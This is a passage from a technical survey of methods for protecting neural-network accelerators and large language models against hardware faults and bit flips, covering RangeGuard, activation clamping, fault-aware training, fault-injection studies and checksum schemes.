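extra multiply-and-accumulate operations, where N is the width of the array, F is the number of affected columns and S is the number of tiles in the layer. AlexNet's largest weight matrix has 4,096 × 9,216 weights, so a 256 × 256 array processes it in 16 × 36 = 576 tiles. One affected column then adds 147,456 operations, or 0.4%.

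If 1% of the elements fail at random, very few columns are free of defects, so a layer that normally uses every column would take about 13 times as long.

The scaling, shifting and reordering techniques in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* also work without new hardware. They increase running time by 17.8% on average and need a self-test that identifies exactly which bit is stuck. The study offers no remedy for an exponent bit stuck at 1, which can turn a small number into a very large one. Pruning with a bypass doesn't depend on which bit is stuck.

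#### Circuits for testing

Defects that appear after deployment require further tests, which FLARE can run without extra circuits. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues compare FLARE with a hardware method that uses spare elements, comparators and a control unit to find the exact faulty element. The hardware method adds about 1.74% to the area of a 256 × 256 array and takes 1,024 clock cycles per test, while FLARE takes one or two.

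*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) presents a test that runs each time the accelerator loads a new tile of weights. It uses four test inputs, adds four clock cycles per tile and takes up 3% of the area of a small 8 × 8 array. One tile can't reveal every stuck bit, but the test finds more defects as different weights pass through the array. The test identifies only the column that contains a defect, so pruning a single element would need a further test.

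### RangeGuard: range protection in the memory controller

RangeGuard moves range checks from the network into the memory controller, the circuit that handles a chip's reads and writes to memory. GPU memory already stores 16 ECC bits with every 256 bits of data, and RangeGuard uses them to protect the approximate size of each number instead of its exact value.

When the GPU writes a block of eight 32-bit numbers, the controller does the following:

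1. It looks up the range that contains each number and gets a 4-bit range identifier.
2. It calculates 16 parity bits from the eight identifiers.
3. It stores the original numbers and the parity bits, and discards the identifiers.

When the GPU reads the block, the controller checks it:

1. It works out the eight identifiers again from the stored numbers.
2. It uses the parity bits to find and correct up to two wrong identifiers.
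3. It replaces each number that had a wrong identifier with a representative value from the correct range, and returns the other numbers unchanged.

The parity comes from a Reed–Solomon code, which treats groups of bits as single symbols. Correcting t wrong symbols requires 2t parity symbols. If each 32-bit number were one symbol, correcting one number would require 64 parity bits. Using 4-bit identifiers as the symbols reduces this to 8 bits, so the 16 available bits can correct two numbers, even if all 64 of their bits are wrong.

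#### A worked example

Ko and colleagues give this example of a range map for BF16:

| Size of the stored number | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to just under 4 | 2 |
| 4 to just under 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 2^127, the number moves from the first range to the last. The controller detects the change and returns 0.5. If the same flip hits a stored 0.02, the controller also returns 0.5, which is 25 times too large but far less harmful than the corrupted number. This map uses only the exponent, so the controller doesn't detect a flipped sign bit.

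Ko and colleagues mention Ranger as earlier work but don't compare its accuracy with RangeGuard's. The next table shows how the rules differ for a stored activation of 2.5 in a layer with a bound of 10:

| Bit flipped | Corrupted value | After clamping | After zeroing | After RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bit 6 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Exponent bit 7 (top) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2 |
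| Top mantissa bit | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

RangeGuard comes closer to the original number in the first three cases because its parity bits depend on that number, while a bound only shows whether a value is unusually large for the layer. But if an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong number, RangeGuard calculates parity from it and later detects no error. Ranger can still limit the wrong number, so the two methods could complement each other.

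#### Error tolerance and cost

Ko and colleagues designed two versions. One uses 8-bit symbols and has finer ranges, and the other uses 4-bit symbols and can repair more regions at once. Two BF16 numbers share each 32-bit region, so each number gets half the symbol's bits.

| | 8-bit symbols | 4-bit symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted 32-bit regions it can repair per block | 1 | 2 |
| Ranges for each BF16 number | 16 | 4 |
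| Area of encoder and decoder | 11,100 µm² | 5,000 µm² |
| Power of encoder | 0.54 mW | 0.18 mW |
| Power of decoder | 0.61 mW | 0.63 mW |

RangeGuard and conventional protection modelled on HBM3 were tested in a billion simulations of each type of memory fault. When a fault affected 32 neighbouring bits, the conventional protection repaired only 0.003% of cases and flagged nearly all the others as uncorrectable. Both versions of RangeGuard kept the error within the correct range every time. If the same block also contained a separate single-bit fault, the 4-bit version still handled every case, while the 8-bit version handled 75% and flagged the rest.

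With protection, ResNet-50 stayed close to its normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10^-7, whereas without protection accuracy dropped sharply at around 10^-8. The 8-bit version did better on this network because its finer ranges give closer replacements.

Conventional ECC restores a single flipped bit exactly, but RangeGuard returns an approximation or leaves a small error in place. Program code and memory addresses must be exact, so the operating system uses otherwise unused address bits to mark each region of memory, and the controller applies either a range map or conventional ECC based on that mark. RangeGuard needs changes to the controller and the operating system, but no extra memory.

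The larger version uses about 87,600 transistors. A thousand copies would take up about 0.04% of a GPU with 208 billion transistors, although supporting more number formats would require more circuits. The average slowdown is 0.008% when there are no memory errors. Each correction takes one more clock cycle, which adds little delay when errors are rare.

### Hardware protection that software methods assume

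Software methods often leave the most difficult faults to the hardware:

| Method | Parts it assumes are protected or free of faults |
|---|---|
| Ranger | Main memory, caches, registers and control logic |
| Fault-aware training by Vinck and colleagues | 32-bit biases and accumulators |
| Ma and Bloom's training and repair | Weight scales and the working copy of the weights |
| Chip-specific pruning | Memories and control logic |

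ECC is common in data-centre GPUs, but Geissler and colleagues note that other systems often protect only selected memory blocks because of the cost. Hoang and colleagues designed FT-ClipAct to work without redundancy or other expensive protection, so it suits a cheap chip better than Ranger does. But they tested it only on faults in weight memory, so their results don't show how well it handles faults in the arithmetic.

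Adding some of the missing protection takes little extra computation or memory. Ranger can't protect a network's last layer, but Chen and colleagues suggest running that layer twice, and in VGG16 it produces only 0.0047% of the values. Ma and Bloom's method also has few weight scales to protect. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 one-byte weights but only 128 scales. If each scale takes four bytes, two spare copies of every scale add 1,024 bytes, or about 6%, to the layer's storage.

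Protecting the 32-bit sums can require far more extra hardware. If a 256 × 256 array has one accumulator register per column, tripling those registers adds 512. But each processing element also holds a partial sum, and tripling all of those registers adds 131,072. Ma and Bloom describe a specialised chip that goes further. ECON-T, which is radiation-tolerant and runs a small neural network, triplicates both its computing circuits and its weight storage.

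## What does each approach leave unprotected?

Activation restriction lets through errors that stay within a layer's normal range. Fault-aware training mainly protects against the kinds of fault used in training, and chip-specific retraining covers only defects that engineers have already found.

In the table below, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, "argued" means the answer follows from how the method works, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far measured it.

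| Fault | Activation restriction | Training with random faults | Chip-specific retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, activation becomes abnormally large | Tested: works well | Tested: helps, mostly alongside ReLU6 | Untested |
| Transient, activation stays in its normal range | Argued: no protection | Tested: helps in 8-bit networks | Untested |
| Transient, in the final layer | Tested: no benefit | Untested on its own | Untested |
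| Transient, in a 32-bit accumulator | Argued: limits the error to the bound | Tested: made training unstable | Untested |
| Transient, in control logic | Tested only together with training | Tested only together with ReLU6 | Untested |
| Any fault that produces NaN | Tested: needs a separate check | Argued: no protection | Argued: a bypass removes a known source |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Tested: helps in floating point, hardly at all in 8 bits | Tested: works well for weights of up to 8 bits | Tested: works only for the mapped errors |
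| Defective processing element, found before retraining | Untested | Tested: helps | Tested: works well |
| Defective processing element, appears later | Untested | Argued: helps, because it needs no fault map | Argued: no protection until the next test |
| Deliberately chosen flips in weights | Tested: helps in floating point, not in 8 bits | Tested: helps against a limited number | Untested |

The entries for control logic come from the neutron-beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, which covered only the combination of ReLU6 and fault-aware training.

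### Errors that stay within the bounds

Suppose a layer's bounds are 0 and 10, and a fault changes an activation from 2 to 9. The clamp leaves the 9 unchanged because it is within the layer's normal range. If the fault had produced 1,000, the clamp would have lowered it to 10, leaving an error of 8, slightly larger than the undetected error of 7.

The clamp therefore guarantees only that no activation in this layer is wrong by more than 10. In the next layer, the resulting error in a neuron's sum is at most

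T × Σ |w_i|

where T is the bound and w_i are the weights on the corrupted inputs. If each of these weights is 0.05, one corrupted input shifts the sum by at most 0.5, but 100 corrupted inputs can shift it by 50.

Errors that stay within the bounds matter much more in some number formats than in others. In Geissler and colleagues' floating-point tests, at most 1.1% of silent errors occurred without an out-of-range activation. In the 8-bit networks that Ma and Bloom tested, the top two bits of the stored weights accounted for 87% of the damage from bit flips. Even a flip in the top bit leaves a weight within its 8-bit range.

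Restriction also misses faults that change a value to zero. If a correct activation of 8 becomes 0, the next layer loses a strong signal, but zero is a normal output for ReLU. Such errors may be common, since zeros made up about half of the corrupted values in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues. Restriction can also miss a fault that removes part of a sum. If a neuron adds the products 3, 4 and 2 and the hardware skips the 4, the result is 5 instead of 9, and both are within the bounds.

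#### Faults after the last check

Ranger also clamps values after pooling and reshaping, but a fault can still change a value after its last clamp, for example in the register that carries it into the next layer's array.

No later clamp can correct a fault in the final layer, and adding a clamp to that layer doesn't help. Suppose the correct label scores 8, another label scores 6, and the largest score seen in profiling was 12. If a fault raises the 6 to 1,000, the clamp lowers it to 12, which is still higher than the correct label's 8.

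#### NaN and exact outputs

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger with fixed-point numbers, which can't represent NaN, so their experiments don't cover NaN values. A clamp built from simple comparisons lets NaN through, but one built from the C functions fmin and fmax replaces it with a bound, because these functions return the other number when one input is NaN. With bounds of 0 and 10, the result is 0 if fmax runs first and 10 if fmin does. An explicit check for NaN is safer than relying on this behaviour.

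Networks that predict a number benefit less from clamping than classifiers do, even when the clamp catches the fault. Late in training, a classifier's activations for each label tend to gather around one point, which leaves some room for error. Ma and Bloom note that networks trained to predict a number don't develop this pattern. The outputs of these networks depend on the size of the activations as well as their direction, so if a fault changes a 2 to 1,000 and the clamp reduces it to 10, the remaining error can still spoil the prediction.

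### Why a faulty weight can corrupt every answer

A flipped bit in a stored weight remains until the system reloads that weight. If the system processes 30 images per second and reloads its weights once a day, a single flip can affect up to 2.6 million images.

Bounding the activations limits the error on each image but doesn't remove its cause. Suppose a channel normally has values between 1 and 3, and a faulty weight drives it to its bound of 10 on every image. If the next layer multiplies this channel by 0.5 to calculate the score for "car", that score rises by 3.5 to 4.5. The network may then answer "car" for almost any image, even though every activation is within its bounds. Geissler and colleagues saw this kind of error in their traffic-camera network, where faulty weights mostly produced the answer "car".

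Flipped bits also accumulate between reloads. Ma and Bloom measured what share of weight bits could be wrong before a network's prediction error rose by 5%. Without protection, the limit ranged from 0.06% in a network that predicts a boiling limit for nuclear reactors to 2.3% in one that predicts the remaining life of jet engines. Their combination of training and run-time repair raised the limit by a median factor of 2.04, compared with 1.62 for ECC. When they allowed error to rise by 50%, the factors were 1.96 for their method and 1.07 for ECC.

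If bits flip at a steady rate, a system with this protection could therefore go about twice as long between reloads. However, these figures measure how much the error rises from each network's own fault-free level, and the boiling network's fault-free error was 11.8% higher with the new method than without protection.

### Faults missing from training

Training with one kind of fault may give little protection against another. Stutz and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with bit errors in different places, then flipped bits in the input images or the activations. All the networks in the table used per-layer weight clipping. The three trained with injected errors had 1% of their weight bits flipped, and the errors in inputs and activations affected 0.1% of bits.

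| Errors injected during training | No faults | 0.5% of input bits flipped | 0.5% of activation bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.04% | 77.20% | 78.42% |
| Weights | 95.38% | 77.60% | 80.17% |
| Weights and inputs | 94.50% | 90.90% | 74.17% |
| Weights, inputs and activations | 90.84% | 86.20% | 86.49% |

Training with errors in the weights gave almost no protection against errors in the input. Adding input errors to the training fixed this weakness, but made the network six points worse at tolerating errors in activations. Training for all three kinds of error gave more balanced protection, but lowered fault-free accuracy by more than four points.

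McCourt and colleagues found that models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training. A chip that ages faster than expected could exceed that rate.

Some errors are too large for a network to learn to tolerate. Suppose a neuron's correct inputs contribute about 10 to its sum, and a fault turns another input into 10^30. To keep the faulty contribution below 1, the weight on that input would have to be smaller than 10^-30, which in effect disconnects it. Since the fault could affect any input, the network would have to disconnect them all. NaN is even worse, because multiplying it by zero still gives NaN. Training therefore has to be combined with a bound, a NaN check or protected hardware. Vinck and colleagues chose protected hardware after faults in 32-bit values made their training unstable.

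### Defects that change after retraining

Chip-specific retraining relies on a fault map that may soon be out of date. About a year into service is when 40% of the GPU defects studied by Zheng and colleagues appeared. The software doesn't bypass new defects that are missing from the map, so the chip computes with wrong values again. Just four defects nearly halved the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' speech-recognition network.

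A network trained on one fault pattern can also lose accuracy when some of those faults disappear. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with a fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of its weight bits, and it reached 92.13% accuracy on that pattern. They then simulated a higher memory voltage, which left only 1% of the bits wrong, all from the original pattern. Accuracy fell to 85.86%.

The network had learned to rely on the errors. For example, if a faulty memory cell always flips bit 6 of a weight stored as 5, the network uses 69 instead, and training adjusts the other weights to suit that value. When the cell recovers, the weight returns to 5 and the adjustments no longer fit. Weight clipping reduced the problem, and accuracy fell only from 92.59% to 91.50%. Pruning with a bypass avoids it, because the removed weight stays at zero whether or not the fault is active.

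Knowing each fault's location still helps when the faults are stable. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) describes a method that moves each weight to the nearest value its stuck bits allow, then trains the network to compensate for the remaining error. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, and each stuck bit halves that number. The study reports that a 4-bit VGG-13 tolerated stuck faults in up to 20% of its bits on CIFAR-10. At that rate, about 59% of the weights have at least one stuck bit.

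#### Finding new defects

Regular tests reveal new defects sooner, but each test covers only certain faults. The FLARE test by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues covers only weight registers. A full test needs complementary weights, such as all zeros followed by all ones, to reveal every stuck bit. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* includes a separate test input for the registers that carry activations across the array. A fault there causes errors in several neighbouring columns, and the first wrong column shows roughly where the fault is.

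Short tests often miss intermittent defects. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined produced an error as rarely as once in 100 million replays. A test that repeats such a computation 1,000 times has only about a 0.001% chance of detecting the error.

Once a test finds a new defect, the accelerator can bypass it and prune the affected weights immediately. Retraining can wait, since pruning alone did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' simpler networks.

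### How realistic are the fault tests?

Many of the results in the coverage table come from software injection, which flips bits in a network's stored numbers or layer outputs without accounting for how the hardware carries out the calculation. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compared software injection with faults in a simulated circuit, using ten 8-bit networks trained on ImageNet.

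Their tool runs most of the network in ordinary software and sends only the small block of the calculation that contains the fault to a detailed simulation of an 8 × 8 systolic array. The tool flips a bit in one register of the simulated array, then returns the result to the software network. They injected nearly 42 million faults and counted how often the top label changed.

| Network | Label changed, software injection | Label changed, circuit-level injection | Ratio |
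|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| DeiT-T, a small vision transformer | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

Two vision transformers account for much of the gap between the averages. For the eight convolutional networks, the averages are 1.36% and 0.47%, a ratio of 2.9. Software injection also misleadingly ranks DeiT-T as nearly four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, although DeiT-T was slightly less vulnerable at circuit level.

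Many circuit faults have no effect because the hardware either never uses the wrong value or multiplies it by zero. But the others can corrupt several outputs, since the array passes the same number from one processing element to the next. Faults in weight registers near the start of a row reached the output more often because more elements used the wrong value.

Software injection can therefore exaggerate how often a fault matters and underestimate how many values it corrupts. The number of corrupted values affects both approaches. Many small errors can add up even if every value stays within its bounds, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that training on single corrupted values didn't make their network more reliable.

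#### Control signals and accumulators

Circuit-level simulation also reveals faults that software injection can't easily reproduce. Each processing element in the array has a signal that marks its inputs as valid. If a fault switches this signal off for one cycle, the element skips a multiplication and its sum is incomplete. Another signal makes the element take over the sum from the element above. If a fault switches it on at the wrong time, the element loses its own sum. The error then spreads down the column, so faults in the upper rows are more harmful. Neither fault necessarily produces an abnormally large number, so an activation bound may miss both.

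Jonckers and colleagues measured an error rate of up to 30% for flips in 32-bit accumulators, while Tonetto and colleagues report an average of 0.55% in *ENFOR-SA*. The two results are compatible because the 30% applies only to the most vulnerable registers and to a small network that was often wrong even without faults, whereas the 0.55% covers the whole array.

Jonckers and colleagues also show that counting wrong output scores can be misleading. In a 2 × 2 array running LeNet on handwritten digits, almost 18% of bit flips in the pooling registers changed the output scores, but hardly any changed the predicted label. The 32-bit registers inside the array became less sensitive as the array grew, so results from a tiny array may overstate the risk in a large one.

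Neither study settles how well activation restriction works in practice. Both used 8-bit networks, where the worst floating-point errors can't occur, and neither compared networks with and without restriction. Tonetto and colleagues also left the memories and the activation unit out of their circuit simulation.

#### Why simpler tests remain common

Simulating a whole chip is slow. Tonetto and colleagues needed 76 minutes to simulate ResNet50's first layer on a complete chip with an 8 × 8 array, but only about 6 seconds to simulate it on the array alone. Their combined method took only 6% longer on average than software injection, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave the circuit out of the simulation, at least for systolic arrays.

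Better sampling doesn't make the injected faults more realistic. The TreeFI method by Bires and colleagues needs up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method to estimate a failure rate, but it estimates the rate for independent single-bit flips. Bires and colleagues explicitly exclude multi-bit and correlated faults. If those faults occur in the real hardware, a precise TreeFI estimate can still be far from the true failure rate.

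*LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studies faults during the training of language models, argues that tests with simple bit flips and short runs can miss delayed jumps in the training loss and silent corruption that only becomes visible much later.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that their protection worked far less well in a neutron beam than in simulation. Simulated results are more useful for comparing protections under the same conditions than for predicting how often a real chip will fail.

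### Deliberately chosen bit flips

Random faults mostly hit unimportant bits, whereas an attacker can choose the flips that do the most harm. Stutz and colleagues developed adversarial bit error training for this case. It replaces the average over random faults with the worst case:

minimise over w: E[ max over w̃: L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

Here w̃ may differ from the stored weights in at most ε bits, with no more than one flipped bit per weight. In each training step, the software searches for a harmful set of flips within these limits and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

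The table shows the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy that Stutz and colleagues found across 80 attempts with different settings. The adversarial version was trained with up to 160 bit flips, and the random version with 2% of all bits flipped. Both also used weight clipping.

| Training | No flips | Up to 160 | Up to 320 | Up to 480 | Up to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or injected errors | 95.11% | 8.82% | 8.82% | 8.82% | 8.82% |
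| Weight clipping | 94.66% | 79.52% | 39.24% | 20.88% | 16.07% |
| Clipping and random bit errors | 94.58% | 85.34% | 66.14% | 45.76% | 19.64% |
| Clipping and adversarial bit errors | 94.46% | 84.80% | 73.78% | 44.94% | 22.57% |

Tolerance to a high rate of random errors does not guarantee safety against an attacker. Random bit error training did about as well as adversarial training except at 320 flips, but a network trained with about 880,000 random flips per step fell below 20% accuracy after 640 adversarially chosen flips.

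Adversarial training helped more on MNIST, where accuracy with 240 chosen flips was 58.34% after adversarial training and 18.84% after random training. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell below 4% at 240 flips with every method. Training with more flips didn't solve the problem on CIFAR-10, because the task became too hard to learn.

These accuracies aren't guaranteed minimums, since a better search could find worse flips. An older search method left the adversarially trained network with 84.47% accuracy at 320 flips, over ten points more than the newer one did. The tests also don't cover attacks that flip bits in inputs or activations, or several bits in the same weight. Stutz and colleagues stored all parameters in 8 bits, so their results don't apply to the 32-bit biases that many integer accelerators use.

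Activation restriction does little to fill this gap in 8-bit networks. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* reports that Ranger left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six convolutional networks tested. Stricter bounds for each channel, applied to every operation, cut the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five networks, the attack still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in at least 96.8% of runs.

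## Do the two approaches work for large language models?

Activation restriction can work in a large language model, but the bounds have to cover more places than in a convolutional network and are often looser. Fault-aware training is harder to judge because much of the recent work on language models checks or rearranges the calculation instead of retraining the model.

### How an error travels through a transformer

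A transformer stores each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes this list through a stack of blocks. Leaving out normalisation, a block turns the hidden state h into h_next in two steps:

u = h + attention(h)

h_next = u + MLP(u)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of large linear layers with an activation function between them. Each block uses residual connections to add its results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an error persists through all the later blocks unless something cancels it. The activation function is inside the MLP, so a clamp there doesn't limit the attention result or the hidden state.

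Attention spreads errors from one token to others. Three linear layers, labelled Q, K and V, compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, uses softmax to turn the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. A fourth layer, O, transforms this average, and the model adds the result to the hidden state.

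Normalisation can turn one wrong number into thousands. Llama models divide every number in the hidden state by the root mean square of the whole list. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers, all of size 1, and a fault changes one of them to a million:

| Treatment before normalisation | Faulty number afterwards | Each healthy number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.000064 |
| Clamped to 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
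| Clamped to 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1.00 |

Normalisation limits the faulty number to 64, but it shrinks the token's other numbers almost to zero. A clamp prevents this only if it is tight.

Activations in language models are hard to clamp tightly because a few of the normal ones are huge. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that in one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, one channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest channel reached 141, so a single bound for that layer would have to be at least 141. Separate bounds for each channel would fit better and take up little memory. All tokens share the same channels, so that layer would need only 3,584 bounds.

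Errors also persist across tokens, because a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, where a corrupted entry affects every token that follows. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* that fewer faults changed the text when they switched off the cache and recomputed the keys and values at each step. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that faults did more harm while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer. They attribute this to the prompt filling most of the cache.

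### How sensitive language models are

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the BF16 weights and activations of two Llama models and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy noticeably at a bit error rate of 10^-10 and did no better than guessing in all 100 runs at 10^-9. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better, but some runs collapsed at 10^-10 and most at 10^-9. These error rates are roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower than those that ruined ResNet-50.

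Ko and colleagues suggest that attention and residual connections cause the difference, but model size probably contributes too. Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same bit error rate flips about 300 times as many weight bits. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 1B model has only about 50 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and failed at nearly the same rates as the 8B model.

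A single bit flip can ruin a large language model. When Ko and colleagues flipped only top exponent bits in Llama-3.2-1B, 10 of 100 runs collapsed at an average of 1.5 flips per run, and one run collapsed at an average of 0.15. Both results imply that each such flip had a roughly 7% chance of ruining the model, although the second rests on one collapse. Flips in the sign and mantissa did little harm at rates below 10^-5.

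The number format may matter even more than the architecture. Liu and Chen flipped about 15.7 million bits in the INT8 weights of Qwen2.5-7B. This rate, 3 × 10^-4, is three million times the rate at which the Llama models began to fail. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. At a perplexity of 100, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Qwen2.5-7B normally scores about 6 and exceeded 100 in only 3.4% of 1,000 runs. The two experiments used different models, and Ko and colleagues also corrupted activations, but a gap this large suggests that the limited range of INT8 prevents most of the worst damage.

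#### Faults in GPU instructions

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read on an Nvidia A100. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, ranging from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as silent corruption if even one token differed from the fault-free output.

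On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault either crashed or produced different text. With eight faults, 85.6% did. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either outcome, 85.9% of runs with eight faults would be affected, so the faults seem to interact very little.

Crashes were much more common than silent errors for most bit positions. Flips in the lower bits caused a crash about 17% of the time and silent corruption less than 1% of the time. Many of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses, which no activation bound can repair. The exception was bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, where a flip silently changed the text in 23.4% of GPT-2 runs and 24.2% of Llama 3.2 runs. One such flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

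Chai and colleagues traced 89% of 200 silent errors to wrong numbers and 11% to wrong addresses. Activation restriction could therefore deal with the main cause of silent corruption, but it would not prevent most of the crashes.

The output layer, which produces a score for every possible next token, was the most vulnerable component. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the faults that altered this layer's results also changed the text. For attention and MLP layers, the figure was usually 3 to 6%, and for normalisation it was generally below 2%. Ranger can't protect a network's last layer. Running that layer twice adds almost no computation in VGG16, but in Llama-3.2-1B it has 128,256 × 2,048 weights, about 21% of the model, so a second run would add about a fifth to the multiplications for each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase would be about 7%.

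The study's comparison of tasks is less reliable because Chai and colleagues used only one problem or passage per task. Some models still solved the GSM8K maths problem in about 60% of runs with eight faults, while GPT-2's success rate on the WikiText-2 passage fell from 68.6% with one fault to below 10% with eight. This difference may come from the chosen examples.

#### Faults in stored weights

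Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, looked at how the text itself goes wrong. They flipped random bits in the stored weights of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that solved competition maths problems, and of several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models that wrote code. They sorted the bad outputs into four groups:

- Token corruption: strings of meaningless or repeated tokens.
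- Language drift: text that switches between languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Logical corruption: fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Premature termination: an answer that stops before it is complete.

As the bit error rate rose, the maths models' errors shifted from logical corruption to language drift and early stopping, and then to meaningless tokens. The shift was more abrupt in the coding models. Their errors were mainly logical corruption at rates up to 10^-9, and above that rate every bad output consisted of meaningless tokens.

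Logical corruption is the only type that closely resembles hallucination in the usual sense of a fluent but false answer, and it is also the hardest to attribute to hardware. The lowest fault rate tested, 10^-12, flips an average of 0.024 bits in a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. At that rate nearly every run is free of faults, so most of the logical errors must be the model's ordinary mistakes.

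Wen and colleagues found that bit flips in attention and MLP weights did the most damage, while the output layer was only moderately sensitive. These results seem to contradict those of Chai and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. At a fixed bit error rate, a component with more weights gets more flips, and the MLP layers usually hold over 60% of a model's parameters. Chai and colleagues counted only faults that had already changed a component's result, which removes the effect of size.

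### What clamping can do in a transformer

Syed and colleagues' tests of Global Clipper showed that a transformer also needs bounds inside its attention blocks, but the tests used networks that detect objects in images. FT2, by Sun and colleagues, clamps activations in language models that generate text. It sets its bounds during the first generated token, so a fault at that point could widen them for the rest of the answer.

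Xie and colleagues provide indirect evidence about restricting activations, because the 8-bit format in their experiments already limits some values. They injected errors into the 32-bit sums that OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B compute from 8-bit inputs. The results of the attention key layer (K) are converted back to 8 bits, which works like a clamp, and beyond a certain bit position, flipping a higher bit did no further damage. The results of the attention output layer (O) stay in floating point and enter the hidden state without such a limit. O and the last layer of the MLP were much more sensitive to errors than the other components.

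They attribute this difference to the normalisation that follows those two layers, where one large error distorts the whole hidden state. This is consistent with Chai and colleagues' finding that normalisation was the most robust component, because an error in the result of normalisation may affect only a few numbers, whereas a large error that enters it changes all of them. The sums just before normalisation are therefore a good place for a bound, if the bound is tight enough.

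RangeGuard shows that limiting errors by size can protect language models very well when the hardware has access to each number's original range. In tests with realistic groups of memory errors, Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10^-7, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10^-6. Without protection, the accuracy of both models dropped sharply at around 10^-10. Accuracy still fell steeply when Ko and colleagues made the ranges much too wide or too narrow for the model's values.

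### Protection without retraining

Three other methods leave the model's training alone but do more than clamp its activations. The table compares them with FT2's clamping.

| Method | Faults it targets | Extra cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping (FT2) | Activations outside the range seen at the first token | 3.42% more time | Errors within the range |
| Statistical checksums (ReaLM) | Wrong sums in matrix multiplications | About 1.4% more area and 1.8% more power, plus recomputation | Memory faults and text generation for one user at a time |
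| Norm-bound checks | Very large results from linear layers | Under 5% more time for the check, plus computing the bounds | Small errors, fused attention and expert routing |
| Rotated Robustness | Flipped bits in INT8 weights | 5.2 to 14.1% more time to read the prompt, 0.5 to 9.8% per generated token | Faults outside the weights of linear layers |

#### Statistical checksums

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. For Y = WX, multiplying the column sums of W by X must give the column sums of Y. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of W are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by X gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of Y. If a fault changes the 22 to 86, the second column of Y adds up to 136 instead of 72, and the difference of 64 reveals the error.

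Ordinary checksum protection recomputes the result after every mismatch. ReaLM first measures the mismatches and recomputes only if too many errors exceed a certain size, because other error patterns are unlikely to affect the text. Engineers find suitable limits beforehand by injecting faults into the model.

Xie and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on the assumption behind Ranger that larger errors are the harmful ones. In the more robust components, such as K, a few very large errors or many small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors was very damaging. A bound could easily miss medium-sized errors. ReaLM can detect them and recompute the correct result, although that takes extra energy.

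ReaLM is designed to let an accelerator run at a lower voltage and to correct the errors that matter. At 0.72 volts, errors in the K layers raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM also used 23.11% less energy than earlier methods. These results apply to one component at a time. For O and the last MLP layer, the energy savings were only 2.4 to 3.4%, because those layers tolerate few errors.

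ReaLM assumes that ECC protects the memory, and it covers only matrix multiplications. When a system generates text for one user at a time, it mostly multiplies a matrix by a single vector, often in separate circuits that ReaLM doesn't check.

#### Norm-bound checks

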